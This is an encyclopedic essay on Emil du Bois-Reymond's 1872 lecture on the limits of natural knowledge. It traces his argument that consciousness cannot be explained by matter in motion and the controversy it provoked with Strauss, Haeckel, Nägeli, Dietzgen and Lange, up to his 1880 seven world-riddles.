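# Emil du Bois-Reymond's 1872 "Ignorabimus" lecture on the limits of explaining consciousness

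## The Leipzig lecture and what its author meant by knowing nature

*Über die Grenzen des Naturerkennens* ("On the Limits of Our Knowledge of Nature") is a lecture that the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond (1818–1896) gave in Leipzig on 14 August 1872. He argued that natural science will never explain what matter and force are, nor how consciousness arises from matter in motion. A scientist facing an ordinary unsolved problem can say *ignoramus*, "we do not know", and hope to know later, but du Bois-Reymond concluded that on these two questions the scientist has to say *Ignorabimus*, "we shall not know". The word became the name of a controversy that lasted into the twentieth century. By the end of 1874 the lecture had gone through three German editions and appeared in Serbian, French and English.

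People still read the lecture mainly for what it says about consciousness. Several philosophers, including Pecere (2020) in *Reconsidering the ignorabimus*, see in it an early version of what David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why any experience accompanies physical processing at all. Du Bois-Reymond's argument about consciousness depends on his very high standard for what counts as knowing something in nature.

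### The physiologist and his audience

In 1841 the anatomist and physiologist Johannes Müller gave his student du Bois-Reymond the problem of animal electricity. Some researchers believed that nerves and muscles produce their own currents, while others thought that earlier experimenters had measured only the electricity produced by metal touching wet tissue. By 1843 du Bois-Reymond had detected the current that accompanies activity in frog muscle (Finkelstein, 2015, *Mechanical neuroscience*). Even a galvanometer with more than 20,000 turns of wire was too sluggish to register a single nerve impulse, so he stimulated the tissue in rapid succession to make the impulses' effects on the needle add up (Winau, 1997, *Emil du Bois-Reymond*). In his best-known demonstration, he put his fingers into vessels of salt water connected to the instrument, waited for the needle to settle, and made it jump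 by tensing one arm.

In a letter to a friend, du Bois-Reymond reported an oath to uphold the truth that only the common forces of physics and chemistry are at work in an organism. Where the known forces were not enough, one could assume new ones, provided that these too came down to attraction and repulsion. He defended the same thesis for his doctorate in 1843. The opposing view was vitalism, the doctrine that a special life force governs living things, and his friend Ernst Brücke, the official opponent, had agreed to play stupid to make it look ridiculous.

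Finkelstein stresses that this materialism was purely methodological. In his work on animal electricity, which began to appear in 1848, du Bois-Reymond treated "force" and "matter" as terms of convenience and compared anyone who took them for real entities to the ancestors who had peopled bushes and fountains with imaginary creatures. The first of his two limits therefore reflected a view he had long held, however it struck his listeners in Leipzig.

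Sources disagree about the offices he held in 1872. Pecere says he was rector of the University of Berlin and president of the Berlin Academy of Sciences that year, and *Der Ignorabimus-Streit* (Bayertz, Gerhard and Jaeschke, 2007) also calls him rector. Winau gives exact dates that rule this out. Du Bois-Reymond became professor of physiology in 1858 and one of the Academy's permanent secretaries in 1867, and he was rector in 1869/70 and 1882/83. James Howard Gore's introduction to du Bois-Reymond's *Wissenschaftliche Vorträge*, an American schoolbook of 1896, gives the same years for the chair and the secretaryship. Du Bois-Reymond therefore came to Leipzig as a former rector and a serving officer of the Academy, which was enough for people to take him as speaking for German science.

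Du Bois-Reymond gave the lecture at the second general session of the forty-fifth meeting of the German Naturalists and Physicians, a society that had first met in Leipzig fifty years before. According to the archive record in the Deutsches Museum's *45. Versammlung in Leipzig 1872*, the congress ran from 12 to 18 August. Bayertz and colleagues remark that such an event practically demanded a eulogy on the achievements of science. Du Bois-Reymond instead began by saying that science could survey its borders, as a conqueror of the ancient world might on a day of rest. He promised to correct two widespread errors about where those borders lie. Some people thought the origin of life was a miracle, though he saw no border there, and those who expected science to explain consciousness one day were overlooking a border that he thought he could prove.

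His listeners also had two older disputes in mind. In the 1850s Carl Vogt, Jacob Moleschott and Ludwig Büchner had used physiology to argue against religion and for materialism, the view that everything that exists, minds included, is matter or depends wholly on it. In his most notorious sentence, Vogt wrote that thought is to the brain what bile is to the liver or urine to the kidneys. Du Bois-Reymond quoted this sentence in the lecture (an English version is in the extracts published as du Bois-Reymond's *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*). From the 1860s Ernst Haeckel and other followers of Darwin joined in. Bayertz and colleagues write that both groups wanted to rebuild the whole view of the world, and society with it, on natural science.

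Few people in the Leipzig audience can have expected du Bois-Reymond to tell them that science had limits. He had stayed out of the dispute over materialism, but his attacks on the idea of a life force had given him the reputation of a hardened materialist. Finkelstein (2019), in *Darwin and Neuroscience*, also calls him the first German convert to Darwinism. He read *On the Origin of Species* in the spring of 1860 and soon taught it in popular lectures, which at their peak drew some 800 students. Natural selection attracted him because it explains the apparent design of organisms without any purpose at work in nature.

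### Knowledge as the mechanics of atoms

For du Bois-Reymond, knowing something in nature means tracing changes in the physical world back to motions of atoms produced by central forces. A central force, such as gravity, acts along the straight line between two particles. Gravity's strength depends on the distance between the bodies and does not change with time. His definition therefore admits only mechanistic explanation, which accounts for an event by the positions, motions and forces of the particles involved.

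His reasons for stopping explanation there were partly psychological. Where such an analysis succeeds, our demand for causes feels satisfied, at least provisionally. He also relied on the conservation of energy, which his friend Hermann von Helmholtz had set out in 1847. A falling stone loses potential energy and gains the same amount of kinetic energy. Heat, electricity and the work of muscles count toward the same total, which never changes. Since the quantity of matter is also constant, every event only redistributes a fixed amount of matter and energy. He held that for someone who has followed the redistribution in full, the change itself leaves nothing to explain. The law also counted against the idea of a life force, since a force that moved a limb without using existing energy would create energy out of nothing.

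Kant had written that a doctrine of nature contains only as much real science as it contains mathematics. Du Bois-Reymond wanted to make this stricter by replacing "mathematics" with "mechanics of atoms". The chemistry of his day did not meet this standard, and he thought it had recently moved further from it. Natural selection hardly does better, since nobody can derive the shape of a beak from the motions of atoms. The definition describes an ideal, and almost nothing scientists knew in 1872 met it.

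One obstacle to the ideal is that atoms in mechanics have mass, position and motion, while the world around us has colours and sounds. Du Bois-Reymond drew on his teacher Müller, who had taught that each sensory nerve yields its own kind of sensation whatever excites it, so that pressure on the eye produces flashes of light. Du Bois-Reymond added that the process travelling along the fibres is the same in all nerves and varies only in intensity. The 1874 translation cites an experiment by the physiologist Vulpian, who cut sensory and motor nerves of the tongue and let them heal crosswise, after which excitation passed from one kind of fibre to the other. If a surgeon could do the same with the nerves of sight and hearing, we would hear lightning as a bang and see thunder as a series of flashes. Sensory quality must therefore arise in the brain regions where the nerves end, and without those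 regions the world would be dark and silent. He told his audience that the biblical "there was light" is physiologically false, because light began when some microscopic creature first distinguished bright from dark with its eyespot.

If all nerves carry the same kind of signal, then our sensations are not copies of things outside us, but it does not follow, as du Bois-Reymond thought, that those things have no qualities of their own. The argument also places colour and sound in the brain, which he thought was made of the same colourless and silent atoms as everything else.

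### Laplace's mind

A complete analysis of nature into atoms would describe each atom's motion by equating its mass times its acceleration with the sum of the forces that all the other atoms exert on it. Each of these forces depends only on the distance between the two atoms. Because space has three dimensions, a universe of N atoms gives 3N linked differential equations. Anyone who could write them down and knew the position and velocity of every atom at one instant could calculate the positions and velocities at any other instant, past or future. Du Bois-Reymond called this system of equations the "world formula". He took the idea of a being who could use it from the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined an intellect that knows all forces and positions and for which nothing would be uncertain.

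The lecture illustrates the idea with an astronomer, who can put a negative value for time into the equations of the moon and find out whether the sun was eclipsed at Piraeus when Pericles set sail for Epidaurus. Laplace's mind could find out in the same way who the Man in the Iron Mask was, or on what day England will burn its last lump of coal. It could set time at minus infinity to see the original state of things, or let time grow without limit to learn when the universe faces the icy standstill that the physics of heat suggested. Leibniz had already gone further than Laplace by supposing that a finite mind of this sort could build a body that imitates the actions of a man.

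No human being will ever come near such knowledge, but du Bois-Reymond held that our mind differs from Laplace's only in degree. He pictured a curve rising from zero towards infinity, with our mind at one height and Laplace's at another, enormously greater but still finite. "We resemble this mind," he said, "for we comprehend it." All that prevents us from setting up the world formula is that the facts are too many and too tangled for us to gather. The knowledge of Laplace's mind is therefore our own knowledge of nature taken to its highest conceivable stage, and whatever that mind could not understand, no scientist ever will. This inference let du Bois-Reymond move from "we do not know" to "we shall not know" without predicting what future research would find.

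In a preface of 1884, du Bois-Reymond complained that his critics merely contradicted him and that nobody had yet objected to this basic inference. The inference is sound if one accepts his definition of knowing nature, so anyone who wants to reject the *Ignorabimus* has to start by disputing that definition. Laplace's mind has perfect knowledge of one kind, the positions and motions of particles under central forces. If a later science explained things by other concepts, it would offer a different kind of knowledge, and the failure of Laplace's mind would prove nothing about what that science could explain.

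### The first limit: matter and force

After setting up his ideal, du Bois-Reymond declared that it is no knowledge at all. Mechanics explains every change by particles and forces that have always existed, but it does not explain the particles and forces themselves. This satisfies us for a while, until we want to understand what they are and find that mechanics has given us only a "surrogate" for an explanation.

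Du Bois-Reymond accepted atoms as physicists used them. A "physical atom" is a mass very small compared with the things we handle, though still divisible in thought, and he considered it a consistent and extremely useful fiction in chemistry and the theory of gases. He objected to the "philosophical atom", an indivisible piece of inert matter from which forces act across empty space, which people put forward as the real and final constituent of things. He thought this idea was absurd, and argued as follows.

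Du Bois-Reymond argued that an atom of inert matter must fill some space, however small, and one then cannot see why it should not be divisible further. It can fill that space only by keeping other bodies out, which takes a repelling force at its surface stronger than any force pressing in, and something that repels is no longer inert. If the atom is instead only a sizeless point at the center of its forces, it fills no space, and nothing remains for the forces to come from or to have inertia. The forces are no easier to understand than the matter, because he found action across empty space inconceivable. He thought physicists had grown used to the idea only by misreading Newton, despite Newton's express warning. The alternative, from Descartes and Leibniz, is to fill all space with matter that moves by contact, but nobody had been able to explain how the same uniform matter makes up both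 dense and light bodies.

Du Bois-Reymond traced these contradictions to our inability to imagine anything we have not met in outer or inner experience. When we divide matter in thought, we keep picturing the small parts as if they were like the large ones, then stop at an arbitrary point and expect the last piece to have new properties that explain what matter is. He said Laplace's mind would understand what matter is no better than we do. It would also fail to understand why matter was in motion at the beginning or, if it was at rest, why it was unevenly spread. He thought this was probably the same riddle as the nature of matter, although he listed the origin of motion separately in a second lecture in 1880.

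Du Bois-Reymond's argument is weak where it moves from what we cannot picture to what we cannot know. Physicists have since learned to work with mathematical concepts that nobody can picture, and have used them to analyze the matter he was arguing about. They found electrons and a nucleus inside the atom, and explained the differences between the elements by the number and arrangement of a few common constituents, much as he had demanded. Fields replaced forces acting directly across empty space. In quantum mechanics, a particle does not have an exact position and velocity at the same time, which Laplace's imagined mind would need to begin its calculation. The choice between small, hard lumps and points without size no longer arises in the form he gave it.

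It is less clear whether physics has thereby answered his question. Cord Friebe, in the volume that Bayertz and colleagues edited, argues that the modern concept of force still contains something ultimately incomprehensible that materialism cannot remove. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists of the 1920s and 1930s, held that the *Ignorabimus* was metaphysics and therefore meaningless. Physics characterises an electron by its mass, charge and spin, which all describe how it behaves. Du Bois-Reymond wanted to know what it is that behaves this way. No measurement could tell him, so the advance of physics neither confirms nor refutes his first limit.

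### The origin of life

Du Bois-Reymond argued that once moving matter is taken as given, the physical world, including life, is intelligible in principle. He traced the earth's history from a contracting nebula to a molten globe, and then to a crust and seas where life became possible. Nobody may ever find out where life first appeared, but he thought the mind Laplace imagined could work it out, because the formation of a living thing from lifeless matter is a question of how molecules are arranged and how they move. A crystal's matter is in stable equilibrium, while a stream of matter flows through an organism and holds it in a balance that can tip either way. He considered this a great difference, but not one that required a new force. The first of the two errors he had come to correct was seeing anything supernatural in the first living things. He called their origin "an exceedingly difficult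 mechanical problem", and held that it would remain one even if nobody ever saw life arise from lifeless matter.

He extended the claim to the richest vegetation, and asked his listeners to imagine the earth covered with it from the equator to the poles. To the theoretical scientist, a tropical forest is only matter in a certain arrangement and motion. He excluded only the insects that pollinate many of the plants, because an insect may feel something.

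## Why consciousness cannot be explained by matter in motion

Du Bois-Reymond left out the insects because he held that mechanical explanation fails at the first feeling on earth, whenever it came. He expected everyone to grant that nobody in 1872 could explain consciousness from its material conditions. He then turned to the hope that science might still do so in hundreds or thousands of years, which he considered an error.

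### Sensation instead of genius

Du Bois-Reymond said that physics cannot explain even the first pain or pleasure of the simplest animal, so the argument does not need examples such as Leibniz inventing the calculus or Mozart composing. In the 1874 translation, he compares this with ordinary physiology, where one contracting muscle already poses the problem of an athlete's greatest feat, and one gland cell poses the whole problem of secretion.

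Du Bois-Reymond had once held that free will marked the limit of mechanical explanation, but he withdrew this claim in the lecture. People can deny that the will is free, but not that they feel pain. Desire, which moves us to act, also presupposes feeling.

Du Bois-Reymond also refused to begin with a soul, because he wanted a proof that assumed nothing about what mind ultimately is. Descartes had made body and mind two different substances that touch in the brain's pineal gland. His followers could not see how one substance could move the other, so they had God move the body whenever the soul willed it. Leibniz compared body and soul to two clocks that always agree because their maker built them so well. Du Bois-Reymond suspected that these philosophers had first defined the soul so that it could not interact with a body, and had then presented the result as a discovery.

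### A gland and a brain in pain

Du Bois-Reymond's proof depends on what he called astronomical knowledge of a material system, which is knowledge complete enough to calculate the positions and motions of its parts at any past or future time, as astronomers could for the planets if their observations and theory were perfect. According to the 1874 translation, the positions of the parts at three successive instants, an infinitesimal time apart, are enough to provide this knowledge. Three such positions give the velocity and acceleration of each part, and so the force on it, but only for that moment. To calculate further, one must also know how the forces change as the parts move. In a revised text of the lecture, published with its 1880 sequel as *Über die Grenzen des Naturerkennens. Die sieben Welträtsel* (1898), du Bois-Reymond instead requires the laws by which the forces vary with distance,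 and the position and velocity of every part at one time.

Suppose a physiologist had this knowledge of a gland and the nerve that excites it. He could follow every atom from the arrival of the excitation to the release of the fluid. Secretion is nothing more than this movement of matter, so his only remaining question would be what matter and force themselves are. Du Bois-Reymond said the same of muscle contraction, the shock of an electric fish and the development of a fertilised egg.

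If the physiologist knew in the same way the brain of someone with an injured trigeminal nerve, the main sensory nerve of the face, he could explain the reflexes, the breathing and the brain's metabolism, along with every motion that accompanies the pain. Du Bois-Reymond thought this would be a triumph. He imagined watching the brain do a sum as one watches the works of a calculating machine, or finding out which motions of carbon, hydrogen and other atoms accompany the bliss of hearing music, and which "molecular storm" accompanies the pain in the face. But the physiologist would still have found only moving atoms, and he could not tell from his description of them that the person felt pain.

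Du Bois-Reymond applied this verdict even to memory, the association of ideas and the effects of practice. He called it an illusion to think that complete knowledge of the brain would explain them, because we would learn only the inner conditions of mental life and not how mental life arises from them. He went too far, because if memory is the ability to store something and use it later, mechanisms can explain it as completely as they explain secretion. His point holds only for what a person feels in remembering.

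Du Bois-Reymond said that astronomical knowledge of a dreamless sleeper's brain would leave nothing in it unexplained. With the same knowledge of the rest of the body, the whole human machine would be deciphered, including its heartbeat and warmth. But with the first faint image of a dream, the same sleeper becomes incomprehensible again. A dreamlessly sleeping brain is hardly simpler than a dreaming one, so the difficulty cannot be that brains are too complicated.

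### The argument in steps

Du Bois-Reymond did not number his premises, but the argument has this form:

1. Even Laplace's mind, which no human knowledge of nature can surpass, could know a brain no better than astronomically.
2. Astronomical knowledge of a brain contains only the positions and motions of its particles and the forces between them.
3. Energy is conserved, so motion in the brain passes completely into other motion or into potential energy, and nothing is left over to cause a sensation.
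4. It is inconceivable how any arrangement or motion of particles could give rise to a sensation.
5. Therefore astronomical knowledge of a brain does not explain its sensations.
6. Therefore no human being will ever explain sensation by matter in motion.

Du Bois-Reymond thought that the argument from energy and the argument from inconceivability would each be enough on its own to show that sensation remains unexplained.

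### Energy

Du Bois-Reymond applied the conservation of energy to the brain. The mechanical cause "passes completely into the mechanical effect" (in the 1874 translation), so a sensation that accompanies the motion has no mechanical cause. He placed the sensation outside the law of causality and said it was as unintelligible as a perpetual motion machine.

If du Bois-Reymond's physics is right, a sensation cannot be an extra physical effect with its own energy, and a brain in pain loses no energy to the pain. But we can sometimes explain something without finding energy that went into it. The motion of a gas's molecules explains its temperature, although no energy passes from the motion into the temperature, because the temperature is a measure of that motion. If pain were related to brain events in a similar way, it would have an explanation and energy would still be conserved.

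Du Bois-Reymond's best answer lies in his qualification that mental processes lack a sufficient reason "for our understanding". Someone who knows how the molecules of a gas move can work out why it expands and why a thermometer in it rises, but no such reasoning leads from the motions in a brain to a pain. This is a good reply, but its point is that we cannot conceive of the connection, which has nothing to do with energy. The appeal to energy therefore adds little.

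Du Bois-Reymond also suggested in the lecture that the soul had developed through natural selection, like other inherited gifts that are useful in the struggle for existence. But if physical causes pass completely into physical effects, a pain cannot help an animal pull back its foot, because the motions in its nerves are already enough to move it. In 1880 he accepted something like this for the will, when he said that the molecular motion accompanying the wish to raise an arm can itself be the push that raises it. On this view, selection favours certain brains and sensation comes along with them, so the usefulness of sensation cannot explain why it developed.

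### The indifferent atoms

Du Bois-Reymond took it as a primary and undeniable fact that a person feels pain, smells a rose or sees red. He then asked what conceivable connection there is between such facts and specific motions of specific atoms. He found it "absolutely and forever inconceivable" that carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen atoms should not be indifferent to how they lie and move. A person in pain is not indifferent to it, but an atom has only a mass, a position and a velocity. None of these gives it a reason to care where it goes, and adding more atoms only adds more of the same properties.

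One way out would be to suppose that each atom has its own consciousness, like the monads, the mind-like units that Leibniz thought made up the world. Du Bois-Reymond mentioned this idea only to show where the alternative leads, though Haeckel later adopted it. The idea assumes consciousness instead of explaining it, and it does not explain how the many small minds in a brain become one person's mind.

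The revised German text includes a test that the 1874 translation lacks. A chord from tuning forks is pleasant, and touching red-hot iron hurts. Du Bois-Reymond said that a mathematician with astronomical knowledge of both events could not work out from this alone which was pleasant. Seeing one person smile and the other scream would help only if the mathematician already knew from experience that people scream when they are in pain. Du Bois-Reymond allowed that Laplace's mind could learn from experience which motions go with which sensations, but it could have a complete list of such pairs and still not know why any of them belong together.

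The argument applies to whole brains as well as single atoms, even though a whole often does what none of its parts can do. Du Bois-Reymond gave an example of this in 1880. Foot-wide lumps of coal, sulphur and saltpetre lie inert side by side, but the same materials explode when ground and mixed in the right proportions. He asked why matter in a still finer state should not also think, but thought the question only seemed justified. An explosion is a motion of gases, which we can in principle derive from the motions of the atoms, but a sensation does not follow from them in this way, however finely we divide or arrange the matter.

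A harder question is whether something inconceivable now must always remain inexplicable. Vitalists had found it inconceivable that mere atoms could make a living thing, and du Bois-Reymond had spent his career opposing them. He could reply that the vitalists only needed to know more about how the parts of an organism work. In the case of sensation, he had granted all such knowledge in advance and found that it did not help, so further discoveries about the brain would not help either.

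Du Bois-Reymond also replied to those who hoped that humans would evolve better brains. He said in 1880 that our species had hardly changed since Homer, and that the earth might become uninhabitable before humans changed enough. He argued that however far the brain developed, it would remain the same type of brain and could at most produce Laplace's mind, which faces the same limit.

This reply works against anyone who expects more knowledge of moving particles to explain consciousness. But du Bois-Reymond's "never" applies only to explanations based on the mechanics of atoms, because his definition of knowledge left out any new concept that might connect physical events with sensations.

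### From Locke and Leibniz to Tyndall

By his own account, when du Bois-Reymond chose his subject he thought it was trivially true that consciousness could not be explained. He was almost ashamed to offer German scientists such a stale idea, and hoped to interest them only through his new proof. In 1880 he quoted two of the older versions of the claim.

Locke asked his reader to imagine dividing matter into particles as small as one likes and giving them any shape and motion. Small particles knock, push and resist one another just as large ones do, so there is no more reason to expect thought from them than from large blocks. Leibniz repeated this passage with approval, and later imagined a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged to the size of a mill that a visitor could walk into. The visitor would find parts that push one another, but nothing that explains a perception.

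Du Bois-Reymond thought that chemistry had weakened this reasoning, since the gunpowder example shows that small particles can do what large lumps cannot. He therefore preferred to start from atoms. His objection holds against Locke, but it is less fair to Leibniz, who enlarged the mill only so that someone could look around inside. The mill argument has another weakness, which is that a visitor may miss the perception because he doesn't understand what the wheels do together. Laplace's mind can calculate everything the parts do together, so if it finds no explanation there, the reason cannot be a lack of physical understanding.

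A few years before du Bois-Reymond's lecture, the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley wrote in *Lessons in Elementary Physiology* (1866) that the way consciousness arises from irritated nervous tissue is as unaccountable as the appearance of the genie when Aladdin rubs his lamp. Huxley only made the comparison, but the physicist John Tyndall gave an argument in an address at Norwich in 1868. Even if we could see every molecule of the brain and follow all its motions, he argued, we would be as far as ever from understanding how those motions are connected with consciousness.

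Du Bois-Reymond acknowledged Tyndall's address in a note, adding that he had taught the proof in his public lectures for years. He thought the address lacked the idea that Laplace's mind marks the boundary of human knowledge. Tyndall had also raised the prospect of beings as far above us as we are above the iguanodon, and had therefore stopped at "we do not know". Since Tyndall had already imagined a complete view of the brain, du Bois-Reymond's main addition was his reason for thinking that even a better observer could not explain consciousness.

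### Mind as a product of the brain

Leibniz had inferred from his mill thought experiment that matter does not produce consciousness, and had assigned consciousness to a separate soul. Du Bois-Reymond did not follow him. He said that a scientist can deny that we will ever understand mental processes from their material conditions without settling whether those conditions produce them. Pecere therefore reads the *Ignorabimus* as an argument about knowledge, combined with scepticism about metaphysics.

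On the second question, du Bois-Reymond thought the evidence favoured the materialists. Sleep, alcohol, anaesthetics, epilepsy, fever and inflammation of the brain all change the mind. Among vertebrates, the brain regions that experiments link to higher mental activity grow as that activity increases. He marvelled that a speck of nervous tissue is the seat of an ant's industrious and brave soul. He would not believe in a soul of the universe until someone showed him a nervous system of matching size somewhere in the world, supplied with warm arterial blood at the right pressure. He also returned to Leibniz's two clocks and suggested that they may agree because they are one clock.

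In one illustration, du Bois-Reymond has the superior mind imagined by Leibniz build an artificial Caesar. It assembles the right number of carbon, hydrogen and other atoms, and gives each the position and velocity that the corresponding atom had when Caesar stood at the Rubicon. The new Caesar would at once have the sensations, ambitions and memories of the old one. The maker could build several, and at the first moment they would differ only in where they stood. The maker would still not understand how the arranged atoms give rise to mental activity.

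Du Bois-Reymond held that nobody could derive the new Caesar's feelings from the atoms. He introduced these feelings with the words "in our view", and he expected them because of the evidence that mind depends on the brain. Someone could therefore accept his argument about explanation and still doubt that the copy feels anything, but they would need a different view of what the brain does.

Du Bois-Reymond applied the same distinction to Vogt, who had compared thought to bile and urine. He objected to Vogt's suggestion that we could understand thought from the structure of the brain as we could understand secretion from the structure of a gland, but not to the claim that the brain produces thought. The public was offended to see thought compared to the work of the kidneys, but du Bois-Reymond said that physiology has no such ranking and that urine is as worthy of research as the eye or the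 heart. He found the same comparison earlier in the French physician Cabanis, and a historian he cites traced it back to a letter in which Frederick the Great disparaged it to Voltaire.

Near the end of the lecture, du Bois-Reymond asked whether the two limits might be the same. If we understood what matter and force are, perhaps we would also understand how the substance underlying them can feel, desire and think under certain conditions. He called this the simplest hypothesis and said that by the usual rules of research it deserves preference until someone refutes it. But he saw no way to ever settle the question and thought further discussion of it pointless.

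This possibility matters for the last sentence of the lecture, which the 1874 translator got wrong. In the translation, the scientist must say *Ignorabimus* to the riddle of what matter and force are, "and how they are to be conceived". The German is *wie sie zu denken vermögen*, which means "how they are able to think", with matter and force as the subject. The English would be right if the German were *wie sie zu denken sind*. The translation makes the final verdict seem to concern only matter and force, but in German it also covers consciousness, and du Bois-Reymond's wording assumes that matter and force do the thinking.

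## The controversy, from Strauss and Haeckel to Hilbert

The Leipzig audience received the lecture coolly, and the controversy began after the lecture was published. In 1880 du Bois-Reymond said that reviews had ranged from joyful agreement to the most dismissive criticism, and that *Ignorabimus* had become a shibboleth that showed which camp a person belonged to. Many critics could not see why consciousness should be harder to understand than the heat of a chemical reaction or the current from a battery. Others assumed that because he thought consciousness could not be explained mechanically, he also denied that it depends on the brain, and some of them praised him as a defender of the immaterial soul.

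### Strauss and the middle station

David Friedrich Strauss, a theologian notorious for his critical life of Jesus, had turned to natural science late in life. He saw that du Bois-Reymond took the mind to depend on the brain, but he objected to where du Bois-Reymond placed the limit of explanation. In an afterword to his book *The Old and the New Faith*, he named three points at which the development of nature seems incomprehensible: the origin of life from the lifeless, of sensation from what does not feel, and of reason from what has none. Strauss could imagine someone finding the origin of life inexplicable and everything after it natural, or explaining nature as far as sensation and giving up at self-consciousness. He found it hardest to accept that only the second point, the origin of sensation, should be inexplicable.

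Du Bois-Reymond answered that Strauss had missed his central point, that the origin of life is a mechanical problem but the origin of sensation is not. He added that he had not said reason would be easy to explain, because if sensation cannot be explained, neither can the higher mental faculties, including reason.

This is a good answer, because Strauss had ordered the problems by how advanced the creature is, and difficulty need not rise in the same order. Strauss also remarked that only time could tell whether the *Ignorabimus* was the last word. Du Bois-Reymond replied drily that it had not been, since Ernst Haeckel had meanwhile spoken.

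### Haeckel, Nägeli and feeling atoms

Haeckel, a zoologist in Jena and Darwin's most energetic German advocate, attacked the lecture in the preface to an 1874 book on human development. He wrote that the *Ignorabimus* only sounded humble and was really the *Ignoratis* ("you do not know") of the infallible Vatican. This was a serious accusation in Prussia because the Pope's infallibility had been Catholic dogma for only four years and the state was fighting the Church over schools and clergy in the *Kulturkampf*. Haeckel placed science under a banner of light and the Church under a black flag, and made clear that he thought du Bois-Reymond belonged with the Church.

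Haeckel's scientific objection was that du Bois-Reymond had forgotten evolution, which might raise our descendants as far above us as we are above our ancestors. Du Bois-Reymond replied, with Haeckel in mind, that even a better brain would face the same limits as the all-knowing intelligence Laplace had imagined.

In 1876 Haeckel argued that every atom has a fixed quantity of force and, in this sense, a soul. Du Bois-Reymond had mentioned this idea in 1872 only as an absurdity, but Haeckel made it a first principle. He claimed that atoms combine and separate because they feel pleasure and displeasure, and that the most ordinary facts of chemistry would be inexplicable without atom-souls. Human will, he thought, seems free only because it is much more complicated than the fixed will of an atom.

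Du Bois-Reymond asked why anyone should add consciousness where mechanics already explains the motion, and why animals need sense organs if their atoms can feel. He also mocked philosophers and physicists who explained gravity by a will in the atoms, since this will would always require two atoms and would have to act in proportion to the product of their masses and inversely to the square of the distance, whether it wanted to or not. Haeckel had also ignored the lecture's question of how a multitude of small minds becomes one. Finally, du Bois-Reymond asked why Haeckel called it Jesuitical to deny that the arrangement of atoms explains consciousness, when Haeckel did not explain it that way either but simply assumed it as a property that can't be analyzed further.

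The last of these replies is the most damaging because it shows that Haeckel had conceded the main point. The joke about gravity works only against atom-souls that are supposed to move atoms. Someone could instead claim that atoms have some faint feeling that does no mechanical work, which would not conflict with chemistry. But they would still have to explain how the small feelings of many atoms add up to one mind, and Haeckel had no explanation.

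The botanist Carl von Nägeli replied in September 1877 at the fiftieth meeting of the same society of naturalists and physicians, in Munich. He agreed that human knowledge covers only the finite things we can perceive and compare, but saw no reason to despair, because he thought nothing stands in our way within that field. He answered the *Ignorabimus* with "we know and we shall know". Du Bois-Reymond, without naming anyone, said that such critics only thought they were contradicting him. They promised knowledge on condition that finite human beings content themselves with human insight, he said, and he had never denied that such knowledge would grow.

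He was right about matter and force, where the disagreement was largely about whether to regret the limits of our knowledge. Nägeli did claim more about consciousness, since he held that molecules already have something like sensation, and so he faced the same difficulty as Haeckel.

The socialist Joseph Dietzgen, a tanner and self-taught philosopher, rejected the idea of a limit. He thought that anyone who calls human understanding limited must be comparing it with an unlimited understanding, which is the God of the theologians in disguise. For Dietzgen the intellect was a piece of nature like any other and belonged to the world it studies. Du Bois-Reymond, however, had been careful to avoid this comparison. He measured us against Laplace's mind, which is finite and fails at both limits as we do. Dietzgen's suspicion applies better to the first limit, where du Bois-Reymond assumed that matter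 has an inner nature for someone to know.

### Lange's two worlds

Friedrich Albert Lange was the lecture's ablest defender. In the first edition of his *History of Materialism* (1866), he had already written that nobody can determine how the subjective side of a sensation relates to the nervous process an observer sees. He praised du Bois-Reymond in the second edition and added a thought experiment, which Pecere quotes at length. Lange imagined two worlds with the same human history, down to every gesture and sound of a voice. In one, people think and feel as we do, while in the other "the whole mechanism runs down like that of an automaton" and nobody feels anything. The two worlds would share the same formula for their motions and could not be told apart by exact research.

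Du Bois-Reymond expected his artificial Caesar, a single physical copy, to feel what Caesar felt. Lange's example involves no such expectation and concerns only what the formula contains. If the formula fits both worlds equally well, someone who knows only the formula cannot tell whether there is any feeling. The example works only if we can conceive of the second world without contradiction, and Lange did not argue that we can. A materialist can answer that if feeling is a brain process, a world with all the same brain processes and no feeling is impossible, however easily we seem to imagine it. Philosophers still debate this reply when they discuss "zombies", imaginary physical copies of people that have no experience.

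Du Bois-Reymond also revised the lecture in response to Lange, who had pointed out an obscurity in the passage where Laplace's mind watches the molecules of a brain as if they were performing a pantomime. In the early editions, that mind does not understand the performance at all. In the revised passage, it can learn from experience what the motions mean.

Lange believed that materialism is a sound rule for research but describes only the world as it appears to us. He also thought that materialists who try to explain consciousness soon attach it to matter, and so drift into the speculation they wanted to avoid, as Haeckel then did. Du Bois-Reymond shared that worry, but he did not welcome being made a follower of Kant and declined the praise of having done a "Kantian deed". He said that philosophy since Kant had become a discipline for initiates and had forgotten the language of common sense,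 and that this was why German scientists could mistake such an old thought for a new one.

### The seven world-riddles

On 8 July 1880 du Bois-Reymond answered his critics before the Berlin Academy, which was celebrating Leibniz's memory. He now distinguished seven difficulties. He called a difficulty transcendent when it seemed to him insurmountable even if we solved those that come before it in the development of nature.

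| Riddle | Verdict in 1880 | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The nature of matter and force | Permanently insoluble | Every account of atoms and forces leads to contradictions |
| 2. The origin of motion | Permanently insoluble | Matter at rest and evenly spread has no reason to start moving, and eternal motion explains nothing |
| 3. The origin of life | Soluble in principle | Life is a state of matter in motion |
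| 4. The apparently purposeful design of nature | Soluble in principle | Natural selection may explain it without a purpose |
| 5. The origin of simple sensation | Permanently insoluble | No motion of atoms makes it intelligible |
| 6. Rational thought and the origin of language | Soluble in principle, once sensation exists | Gradual steps lead from simple sensation to thought |
| 7. Free will | Undecided | The riddle disappears if we deny free will and is insoluble if we do not |

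The second riddle is the weakest of the three that du Bois-Reymond thought permanently insoluble. He treated matter as naturally at rest and motion as an accident that needs a cause, but in the mechanics he relied on, a body moving steadily in a straight line needs no more explanation than a body at rest. The remaining question is why the universe began in one state and not another, and this applies to rest as much as to motion.

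He defended the third verdict with an argument for believers. Geology and the theory of descent, he argued, leave room for at most one divine intervention, the creation of the first simple germs of life. It would be worthier of an almighty creator to do without even that one, and to give matter from the start such forces that life had to arise by itself. Anyone who accepts this also accepts that life can arise mechanically, even though Louis Pasteur's experiments had ended the hope of observing this under a microscope.

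Du Bois-Reymond was more cautious about design in nature. He had once compared the theory of natural selection to a plank that barely keeps a drowning man afloat, and his opponents had gleefully changed the plank to a straw when they repeated the comparison. In 1880 he insisted on the difference, pointing out that a decent plank has saved many lives.

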